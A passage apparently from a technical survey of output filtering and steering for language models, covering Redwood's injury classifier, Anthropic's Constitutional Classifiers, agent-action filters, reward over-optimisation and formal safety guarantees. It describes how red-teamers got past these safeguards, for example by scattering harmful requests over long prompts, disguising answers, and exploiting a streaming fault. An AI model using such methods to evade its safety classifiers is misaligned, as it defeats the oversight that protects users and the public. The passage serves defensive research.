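| Topics | Steering | 10 | 46.9% |
| Topics | Both | 33 | 51.7% |
| Sentiment | Reranking | 10 | 41.5% |
| Sentiment | Steering | 31 | 39.6% |
| Sentiment | Both | 310 | 73.7% |

Reranking matched steering on sentiment with a third of the computation. Steering did better on topics, but it also used three times as much computation as reranking, which may explain part of its lead.

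The same count can be used to decide whether to steer drafts before filtering them. If plain drafts pass the filter at a rate of Z, each accepted text takes 1/Z units. If steered drafts take c units each and pass at a rate of Z′, each accepted text takes c/Z′ units. Steering therefore saves computation only if it multiplies the acceptance rate by more than c. PPLM fell well short of this. With a perfect judge as the filter and the average success rates above, an on-topic text would take 9 units from plain drafts and 21 from steered ones, and a text with the target sentiment would take 5 and 78. A steering method that needs less computation per draft could reverse this. At two or three units per draft, which is typical of GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 Large, the same improvement on topics would reduce the total to between four and six units.

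In Chittepu and colleagues' comparison, the imbalance went the other way. If the two scorers are each as large as the base model, best-of-20 takes 60 units of computation per answer, with 20 for writing the drafts and 40 for scoring them. ARGS takes about 101, because both scorers have to evaluate 50 candidates at every token. CD-Q takes three, because its scorers evaluate every possible next token in a single pass. Best-of-20 beat ARGS with less computation, but it needed about twenty times as much as CD-Q. With three units, reranking could produce and score only one draft, so it would have no alternatives to choose from.

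Waiting time can differ greatly from total computation because drafts can run in parallel. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE generated about 29 continuations per prompt, whereas RAD needs about 3.4 units of computation by the earlier estimate. Yet TIDE took only about seven times as long, 4.42 seconds compared with 0.61. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TIDE averaged 8.99 seconds and RAD 1.00. TIDE finished half of the prompts within 3.25 seconds, but a minority of difficult ones raised its average.

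Once trained, a Safe-RLHF model uses one unit of computation per answer, compared with 60 for best-of-20, so a service that handles millions of requests under a fixed policy would soon make up for the computation used in training. Best-of-20 makes more sense when there are few requests. It also makes more sense when the policy changes often, because LARA can recalculate λ from its stored samples in about two minutes.

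## How reliable a filter can be made

Most of the systems described so far failed at least about 1% of the time, which is too often when a single bad output could do great harm. Redwood Research tried to do much better with its story filter, the project in which Shlegeris proposed a stricter threshold after each rejection. Redwood Research later described the aim as a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell. The filter very rarely failed on ordinary stories, but people who went looking for failures kept finding them. Companies that put classifiers on public chat models have the same difficulty, and also have to stop a harmful answer before much of it reaches the user.

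### The story task

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. The new sentence was not allowed to describe anyone being injured. They used injury as an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe because ordinary people could recognise it and small models could learn to.

A sentence failed if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. This definition was hard to apply to fan fiction. According to Redwood Research's project plan, damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, but the labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

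The base model was a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo that the researchers had fine-tuned on stories. The classifier had 304 million parameters, and they trained it on 166,210 sentences that contractors had labelled. The program generated sentences until the classifier accepted one, or stopped after 100 failed attempts.

### A strict threshold at little cost in quality

The classifier accepted a sentence only if it estimated the chance of injury to be below 0.174%. At this threshold, it rejected about 30% of the base model's sentences, although only 2.4% of the model's sentences were injurious.

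When the filter was running, it rejected more of the sentences drawn, between 50% and 60%, because violent scenes needed many attempts and so made up a large share of the draws. It therefore took an average of 2 to 2.5 draws to get an accepted sentence, compared with 1.4 if every prompt had the same 70% acceptance rate.

To measure quality, contractors compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one for the same prompt and chose the better continuation. A score of 50% would mean filtering did no damage. Ziegler and colleagues picked the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. They then checked it on 5,000 new prompts, where the filtered sentences scored 49.3%. The program found no acceptable sentence for four of those prompts, which were counted as losses.

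The overall score of 49.3% partly hides the loss from filtering, because roughly 70% of the comparisons were automatic ties. The researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone whenever the classifier would have accepted the unfiltered sentence as well, since either sentence could then have come from either system. This is a sound way to save labelling, but filtered sentences must have scored about 47.7% in the remaining comparisons, which is still a small loss.

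The choice of prompts also helped keep quality high. Shlegeris had noted in the plan that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury, so the test mostly measured quality where avoiding injury was easy. Stories also have many good enough continuations, which makes it easier to filter them without losing quality. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that he would expect such a strict threshold to reduce quality more on tasks with few good answers.

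### Two misses in 2,447

For the main test, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new sentences from the unfiltered model. At least two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious sentences, of which the classifier accepted two. It also wrongly rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. Putting these numbers into the leak-rate formula, with 2.4% of sentences injurious, gives 0.0027%. The researchers' own estimate is 0.003%, about 800 times lower than the unfiltered rate.

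The two figures differ slightly because the formula treats all prompts alike. Suppose the classifier accepts every continuation of a quiet scene but only a tenth of the continuations of a fight scene. The test set has one sentence per prompt, so only about one fight scene in ten supplies an accepted sentence. When the filter is running, it keeps drawing until it has an accepted sentence for every fight scene. Counting the misses among accepted sentences in the test set would therefore give fight scenes a tenth of the weight they should have, and the classifier has the most chances to make a mistake on them.

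The researchers corrected for this by drawing another 100 sentences for each prompt to estimate its acceptance rate, and giving each accepted sentence a weight of one divided by that rate. The fight scene in the example gets a weight of 10. The estimated leak rate is then

total weight of accepted injurious sentences / total weight of all accepted sentences.

This allowed them to evaluate several classifiers with one set of labels, instead of paying people to label each filter's output separately.

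The estimate is very uncertain. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and should add up to about 100,000, since each prompt contributes one to the total on average. An estimate of 0.003% therefore means the two misses had a combined weight of about 3. One more miss with a weight of 100 would have added about 0.1 percentage points, making the estimate more than thirty times as high. Ziegler and colleagues think their sample probably lacked a few misses like this.

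Their 95% confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts at random, runs from 0 to 0.007%. About one resample in seven would contain neither miss, so the interval starts at zero even though the true rate can't be zero. The upper end is probably too low, because resampling can't produce kinds of failure that the original sample lacked. Even without the weights, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average anywhere between 0.24 and 7.2, a thirtyfold range.

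At such low rates, the definition of failure also begins to matter. The study's four classifiers missed four different sentences in total, and the researchers thought only one of these clearly described an injury. In another, one character tells a second that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he was injured or drunk. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the researchers had defined failure narrowly for the evaluation and trained the classifier on a broader definition, to leave a safety margin.

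### Training on failures

The researchers had expected most of the reliability to come from *adversarial training*, which is repeatedly searching for inputs that fool the classifier and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote some examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and the contractors then produced more with software that helped them revise existing texts. Each classifier in the comparison was trained on one more source of examples than the one before, but all had the same amount of training data.

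| Adversarial examples in the training data | Misses in 2,447 | Estimated leak rate | Harmless sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.0030% | 25.5% |
| Written by hand | 3 | 0.0049% | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 27.8% |
| Plus software-assisted revisions | 2 | 0.0022% | 24.5% |

The leak rates in the table are too uncertain to rank the classifiers. Finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would take roughly 30,000 labelled sentences, which Redwood Research estimated would cost about $10,000. Collecting 30 failures, still a small number for comparing classifiers, would require labelling about a million accepted sentences and cost more than $300,000.

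Adversarial training made new failures harder to find. Contractors using the software took 13 minutes on average to find an example that fooled the first classifier, and 26 minutes for the last. The last classifier also correctly classified most of the examples that had fooled earlier ones.

One reader of Redwood's first account had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and objected that a doubling was not much. Ziegler agreed that there was a long way to go. Another reader questioned the comparison between spending $8 to find a failure with the software and $10,000 to find one by random sampling, since people deliberately looking for failures would beat random sampling without any software. A follow-up test suggested that the software itself made contractors about twice as fast at finding failures.

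Redwood Research later added a note to its first account saying that the tone was "overly positive". Its retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated the worst ones. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage that explicitly describes a character's violent death. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the passage.

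The retrospective suggests several reasons, which the team describes as informed speculation. The team had asked contractors to drive the classifier's score as low as possible, and ambiguous injuries were the easiest way to do that, so most of the contractors' examples were borderline. These examples gave the classifier little training on blatant failures. The team also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the final set, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks. Part of the measured improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples without getting better at recognising injuries.

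The models were also small. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted more than 99% of the software-assisted revisions held back for validation, so it had hardly learned from that kind of example. A larger model would probably have done better, but the team thought this would have taught them little about the danger they cared about. They were concerned with catastrophes that require a system capable enough to cause them on purpose, not with accidental failures by a classifier that doesn't understand a sentence.

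In the project, a plain classifier with a strict threshold was enough to make failures very rare on ordinary prompts, but it failed within minutes under deliberate attack. A public chat service can expect both ordinary users and attackers.

### Stopping an answer partway

Redwood's program could wait for the whole sentence before showing anything, but chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a *streaming* classifier that judges the answer at every token. The classifier was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

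The system has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Both are language models fine-tuned on examples that other language models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about which content is permitted and which is restricted. Listing the permitted topics is as important as listing the restricted ones, because otherwise the classifier tends to block harmless chemistry.

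At each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the prediction exceeds a threshold. The basic training method is the same as FUDGE's, with every prefix given the label of the whole text. FUDGE, however, uses its predictions to reweight the candidates for the next token. The output classifier needs much less computation because it scores only the token the model drew, while FUDGE scores 200 candidates.

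A program that halts text already being shown may stop too early and lose harmless text, or too late and reveal harmful text. In the two-word example, stopping after the first word, like rejecting segments, loses "B, safe" and still shows the unsafe endings that follow A. Waiting for the ending before judging would keep "B, safe", but every unsafe ending would already be on the screen. A program can avoid both errors only if it judges the ending before showing it.

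A decision to stop can't be reversed, so one false alarm anywhere in a long answer ruins it. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far, which determines whether the system stops. This teaches the classifier to raise its prediction only when it is confident.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to this system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They consider two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. A classifier trained in the usual way learns to give the opening a 0.5 chance of harm. That forecast is correct, and a steering program would need it, but it is a poor reason to stop a harmless opening. They therefore changed the training so that the classifier was not penalized for calling the opening harmless, but was penalized heavily for a confident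 alarm during a harmless answer. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger a stop. With these changes, the classifier detects harm already under way more than it predicts harm to come, so some harmful text may have to appear before it reacts.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often their system stopped an output too late. In a test on 10,000 outputs from automated attacks, the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each output blocked by the answer classifier at the token where the system would have stopped it, then had a language model judge whether the visible part was already harmful. The model judged 117 of these harmful, or 1.17% of all outputs. These late stops added about a third to the 3.3% that the system never blocked.

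### What the red-teamers found

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps of a dangerous process.

Outsiders were offered up to $15,000 if they could get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten test questions. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine contained more than six answers at that level, and none contained more than five with the full detail of an unguarded model.

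However, this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a practical version with smaller classifiers, better training data and a constitution about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added an estimated 23.7% to the computation. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but they did not test this version with the low refusal rate.

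The answer classifier accounted for only part of the protection. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% when the system also had the prompt classifier, and 0.5% when it had both classifiers. The answer classifier also had far less text to process, since the average answer had 607 tokens and the average input about 19,300 in the traffic that the researchers used to estimate computation.

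### Judging the answer together with the question

By 2026, further testing had shown two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could spread a harmful request over a long, innocent-looking prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the question. Each classifier then had only part of the evidence. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that scattered the request and disguised the answer, though a reader could still decode the answer without the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. Because the loss varied so much, they expect attackers to find versions that do less damage.

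They fixed this with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer in the context of the question. This took 50% more computation because a larger model had to check the answers, so they added a first stage that needs less computation. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal.

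In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Redwood Research had proposed a similar design in 2022, with the classifier as an extra output of the story generator, but hadn't built it. Like PPLM, a probe requires access to the model's activations.

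The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores. The combination worked better than either alone, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes, since their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. A second opinion helps when its mistakes differ from those of the first, which was largely not the case when Iyengar asked several language models to judge the same mathematics answers.

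According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also describe two-stage filters. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the content, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreaks directly.

Red-teamers attacked all four of Anthropic's designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

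| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Relative computation | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is harder to establish, for the same reason as in the story project. The oldest design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about one time in twenty. Anthropic also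 raised the rewards and replaced half of the questions between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare. Judging the answer in context probably helped, but these counts are not enough to rank the three newer designs.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack in the reward programme did so against the two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether an attack is found therefore depends as much on who is looking, and for how long, as on the classifier.

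Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so the change of design can explain only a small part of the drop. Some of these refusals may have been correct. At a rate of 0.05%, a service that receives a million requests a day would refuse 500.

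Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the classifier's signal to help choose tokens. This would turn the halting classifier back into a steering method, which could redirect an answer instead of cutting it off. They haven't reported a test of the idea. A probe trained to call harmless openings harmless might steer poorly, because steering requires predicting whether an opening will lead to harmful text, and this training removes that prediction.

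### Holding text back

A filter can block only text that the system hasn't yet released. During red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software. After the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, the software sent up to 128 more tokens, so harmful text still reached the user.

A service can reduce this risk by displaying text with a delay. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 50 delays the answer by one second and gives the classifier 50 more tokens to judge before the user sees any of them. Holding back a complete answer of 607 tokens would take about 12 seconds, but the service could then use an ordinary whole-text filter and replace a rejected answer with a new one. If the service streams the answer instead, it can replace it only by erasing text the user has already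 seen.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. Half a sentence of technical instructions is usually of little use, so a slightly late stop may be tolerable, but an insult or someone's private address can do harm within a few tokens.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate why partial failures may also matter less for long technical processes. Suppose a process has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If a user of an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step, they complete the process 7.7% of the time. If a guarded model gives full detail for 60% of the steps and partial detail, with a 50% chance of success, for the rest, the average chance per step falls to 77% and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about two in a million. These figures assume that the steps are independent and allow no second attempts, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a real user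 could often recover from a mistake by asking again.

### Filtering an agent's actions

Agents are language models connected to software that carries out their commands, such as to send an email or delete a file. They are easier to filter than chatbots in one way, because nobody reads a command as the model writes it. The software can therefore apply ordinary rejection filtering to each command, which is a short text. It holds the command until it is complete, has a classifier judge it, and asks the model for another if the classifier rejects it.

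Repeated steps work against the defender when the filter is screening an agent's actions, however, because a single irreversible mistake can do lasting damage, whereas someone following dangerous instructions needs every step to succeed. If a filter let through a catastrophic action 0.003% of the time, the rate estimated for the story filter, an agent would have about a 3% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over 1,000 independent actions, and about a 95% chance over 100,000.

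A slower and better check may be practical for irreversible actions. Ziegler and colleagues assume that someone can judge any single output correctly, but that judging every output would take too long. A two-stage system needs this judgement only for suspicious cases. If the first stage sent 5.5% of actions to the second, as Anthropic's probe does with conversations, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would leave 55 for a person to review. But the person would never see a dangerous action that the first stage had missed.

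Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that lies in the sequence. Copying a customer database may be routine, and so may sending a large file to an outside address, but doing one after the other could be theft. A filter for agents therefore has to consider the earlier actions and where the next one might lead. This again requires predicting the future, which is harder here because the outcome depends on other people and programs as well as on the model.

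Filan raised with Ziegler the related problem that a system might steer itself into a situation unlike any in its tests and fail only there. Ziegler replied that such steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which the people overseeing the system should detect and stop. The story project couldn't test this, because it judged single sentences and its generator did not aim to reach such situations. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions, and say this leaves open how well their classifiers would work in other settings.

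Stopping an agent partway through a task isn't always safe, whereas stopping a chatbot mid-answer just leaves unfinished text. For example, an agent moving a company's records to a new system could have deleted the old copy before a classifier blocked the command to write the new one. To avoid this, the filter has to judge the plan before the first irreversible step, when it has the least evidence of where the plan will lead.

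## Imperfect classifiers under optimisation, and what formal guarantees cover

A filter accepts any text that passes its threshold, but best-of-n and steering keep favouring higher scores, and the texts with the highest scores may be ones that the classifier overrates. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. It also limits what a safety guarantee covers, because a guarantee about the classifier's score applies to actual harm only to the extent that the score tracks harm.

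### A score that rises while quality falls

Suppose a base model writes plain answers, good answers, and bluffs, which are confident but worthless. A scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1. It scores plain and good answers correctly but gives every bluff a 1.

| Kind of answer | Share of drafts | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 19% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bluff | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

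The scorer is wrong about only one draft in a hundred, so it would look excellent in a test on random drafts. But best-of-n returns a bluff whenever the drafts include one.

| Drafts (n) | Average score | Average true quality | Bluffs returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 92% |

At first, extra drafts help because they make it more likely that at least one is good. True quality peaks at ten drafts and then falls, while the score keeps rising. The scores don't show where quality peaks, so someone has to judge the answers independently at several numbers of drafts to find out. Making bluffs ten times rarer raises the peak quality to 0.78 but only moves the peak from ten drafts to twenty.

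Gao and colleagues described over-optimisation in early work on best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports it on a standard set of school mathematics problems, with several base models. As n grew, the reward model's score kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell.

### How much a scorer's error costs

Huang and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every method of this kind. They define the scorer's error, ε², as the average squared difference between score and true quality over the base model's texts, which is 0.01 in the example. For a base model p and a target distribution q, they measure how hard q is to reach as the average of q(x)/p(x) under q. For a rejection filter, this average is 1/Z, the expected number of draws.

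Consider any method that can only draw texts from the base model and look up their scores and probabilities. For any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the method falls short of some target, with an average ratio of at most C, by at least

√(C × ε²) / 4.

If the target texts make up one draft in 16 and the error is 0.01, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they make up one draft in 100 and the error is the same, the shortfall is 0.25. More computation doesn't help, because the scores lack the information needed to tell good texts from overrated ones.

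Best-of-n can match this limit if the operator chooses n well and the target never makes any single text much more likely than the base model does. If the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's is small only on average, best-of-n can do worse than the limit. It also gets worse once n passes a critical value.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises the average ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. The difference matters most for rare texts. In the example, a system that returned only good answers would have a KL divergence of 1.7 nats and an average ratio of 5.3. A system that returned only bluffs would have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, less than three times as large, but an average ratio of 100, about 19 times as large.

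Under such a penalty, the best distribution multiplies each text's probability by a factor that is zero below some cut-off and rises linearly above it. With the cut-off at 0.5, a bluff gets 1.7 times the factor of a good answer. The output is then 92% good answers and 8% bluffs, with a true quality of 0.74. A program could produce this mixture by discarding plain answers and keeping 60% of the good ones and every bluff, which takes about eight drafts per answer. Allowing up to a thousand drafts would not change the mixture.

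This matches what Huang and colleagues found on the mathematics problems, where accuracy didn't fall as the number of drafts grew. The operator still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and needs a measure of true quality to do so. If the penalty is too weak, the cut-off rises above 0.8 and only bluffs remain. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method is fairly robust to this choice.

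### Steering too hard, and capping the reward

Token-level steering has the same problem, with control strength in place of n. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to the base model's score for each candidate token. They used Qwen3-8B on 1,000 chat prompts and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the steered answers with the model's unsteered ones.

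Wang and colleagues saw no reward hacking at a strength of 0.5. As they raised the strength to 2, the average reward went up, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40%, so GPT-4 preferred the unsteered answers in most comparisons. They distinguish this from the failure that Khanov and colleagues had reported at large weights, where the reward itself falls. An operator who monitors only the reward would miss the failure that Wang and colleagues found, because the reward rises as the answers get worse.

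They then capped the reward any one token could receive. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward and raised the win-or-tie rate at the higher strengths, but only the cap of 2 prevented reward hacking altogether.

Capping the reward limits how far a high reward can outweigh a low probability. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the strength is s, steering can change the relative weight of two tokens by at most a factor of e^(sB). At a strength of 2, that factor is about 22,000 with a cap of 5 and 55 with a cap of 2. For rewards on whole answers, Wang and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on the KL divergence, proportional to sB. The proof doesn't quite cover their experiment, which capped high rewards but set no lower limit on negative ones. When the limit applies to each token, the divergence can still build up over a long answer.

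The drawback of capping is that it hides the difference between acceptable answers and better ones. On a set of Reddit-style questions, a plain cap lowered the average reward of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the base model's 2.95. The cap made little difference with ARGS.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best reward that stays between 0 and B. They proved that it gives B to every answer whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average original reward that the model achieves when steered with the new reward. A smoothed version raised the average reward on the same questions to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with Controlled Decoding. Across all their tests, GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods in 59% to 75% of comparisons.

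However, the theorem assumes the reward model correctly represents what the user wants, so the reward is "best" only as measured by the reward model. In the example with bluffs, if answers above the threshold get 50 times the weight of the others, the threshold is 0.79, good answers and bluffs get the same boost, and true quality is 0.74. With 1,000 times the weight, the threshold rises to 0.96, only bluffs get the boost, and true quality drops to 0.05. A tight bound is therefore still necessary with the two-valued reward.

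A high score can reflect the particular scorer as well as the quality of the text. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The top-ranked answer was the same for one pair of models 35.7% of the time and for another pair only 19.7%, where chance would give 10%. The result of best-of-ten selection therefore depends heavily on the reward model. Wang and colleagues' own method still beat the alternatives when they evaluated it with a different scorer from the one that guided it.

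### Stopping at a fixed threshold

In the same example, a rejection filter that accepts scores above 0.7 returns a good answer 95% of the time and a bluff 5% of the time. Average true quality is 0.76, which is higher than best-of-n achieves at any n, and the filter needs five drafts on average. Raising the cap on drafts can't change the mixture, because the filter accepts a score of 0.8 just as it accepts a score of 1.

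This protection depends on where the operator sets the threshold. At 0.9, the filter rejects every good answer and returns only bluffs, each after an average of a hundred drafts. Even at 0.7, bluffs are five times as common as in the base model's output. That trade-off is acceptable if a bluff is merely useless, but not if it is dangerous.

Value-filtered decoding removes every candidate token after which the estimated chance of a safe ending is below a fixed threshold c, and leaves the remaining tokens in their original proportions. An error in the estimate therefore matters only if it puts a token on the wrong side of the threshold, whereas in exponential steering every error changes the token's weight.

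*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* tests this by adding random noise to the estimates. The filter produced a larger share of harmless answers than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but most of its lead existed without noise. On one dataset, the heaviest noise reduced the filter's share from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding's stayed at 79.5%. Controlled Decoding ran at such a low strength that it could change the relative weight of two tokens by at most 22%, so the noise had little steering to distort. The experiment supports using the filter, but it is weak evidence that thresholds withstand noise better.

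### InferenceGuard: a safety budget for every answer

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims in this field in its title, because "almost surely" means "with probability one" in mathematics. Its method, InferenceGuard, uses a cost model that gives each partial answer a safety cost of zero or more, and allows each answer a total budget.

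The program tracks the remaining budget. With a budget of 1 and no discounting of later costs, tokens with costs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 leave 0.6, then 0.3, then −0.2. The objective treats any answer that has used up its budget as infinitely bad. This is much stricter than a limit on average harm, such as LARA's. An average limit of 1 would allow one answer in ten to have a cost of 10 if the other nine had a cost of zero.

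Under several premises, the theorem guarantees that any text generation method with a finite expected cost under this objective stays within the budget with probability one. Any nonzero chance of exceeding the budget, multiplied by the infinite penalty, would make the expected cost infinite.

The cost model must be accurate. If it assigns no cost to "What a brave haircut", an answer containing that sneer counts as safe. The costs must also never be negative, so that a polite ending can't cancel the cost of an earlier insult.

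For every prompt, the base model must be able to write at least one answer that stays within the budget.

The theorem describes a solution to the optimisation problem, but InferenceGuard only approximates one. It searches a limited number of continuations, and when it can score only complete answers, it uses a small trained network to predict how a continuation will turn out. If every continuation it tries exceeds the cost limit, it has no safe option to choose. InferenceGuard also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. Some answers can then exceed the limit while the expected cost stays finite, so the proof needs an extra step.

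The theorem needs no assumption about which prompts users send, as long as these premises hold for each one. This is an advantage over statistical guarantees, but the premises are hard to satisfy. Ji and colleagues report that 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had. Alpaca's unsafe answers show that the theorem's premises didn't all hold for the program they ran. Beaver's perfect score doesn't establish that answers are safe with probability one, since even 1,000 safe answers in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

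### Value-filtered decoding: limits on needless intervention

Only one of the two groups of guarantees for value-filtered decoding concerns safety, and it assumes an exact future predictor. With such a predictor, for every prompt, the filtered model is at least as likely as the base model to write a safe text, and the chance of a safe ending is at least c at every point in the text.

An exact predictor would give a stronger guarantee that every output is safe, because an unsafe finished text has a value of 0 and the filter would remove any last token that completed one. The filter could remove every possible next token only at the first step. After that, each prefix has a value of at least c. This value is an average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one of those must also be at least c.

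Real predictors are far from exact. The probabilities from the researchers' own predictor were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the position in the text. Filtering with it sometimes turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. In one example, the base model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and suggested reading about the history of the term. The filtered model began with the same words but switched mid-sentence to describing the contents.

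The other results limit how often the filter disturbs a text that would have ended safely anyway. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the predictor is exact, the share of safe texts that the filter disturbs is at most

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

When c is 0.2 and p is 0.9, the limit is 2.8%. In the two-word example, where p is 0.5, the limit is 25%, and the true share is 10% because the filter blocks "B, safe". The proof treats the evidence that a text will end badly as a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one unit has at most a one in k chance of ever holding k units, so strong evidence of a bad ending rarely builds up in a text that ends well.

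A second version of this result works with any predictor, however poor. The researchers collect texts that ended safely and record the predictor's lowest value in each. They then set c so that few of these lowest values fall below it. With 999 texts and a target of 5%, at most 49 may fall below c. The filter will then disturb a new safe text with probability at most 5%, if the new prompt and text come from the same source as the collected ones.

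Even a predictor that produced random numbers would satisfy this theorem. Calibration would set the threshold low enough for most safe texts to pass, but the filter would be useless against unsafe ones. The guarantee protects the base model's good answers but doesn't limit how many bad ones get through.

Tightening that protection made the filter less effective at preventing harmful answers. On one set of chat prompts, 84% of the base model's answers were harmless. With needless interventions limited to 5%, the figure was 83%, no better than without the filter. Raising the limit to 45% increased it to 93.5%, and a limit of 65% increased it to 96%. With the limit at 85%, the program frequently found no acceptable token among its candidates and had to use one the filter had rejected. A Llama model labelled the answers for safety, and it agreed with the researchers on 256 of the 280 they checked.

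### Three claims about safety

The word "guarantee" can refer to very different claims about a controlled system.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Every output passes the classifier | A check on each finished text before release, and working software |
| Few outputs are unsafe on a known range of prompts | A representative sample of prompts and reliable labels |
| No output is unsafe on any prompt | A classifier that never accepts an unsafe text |

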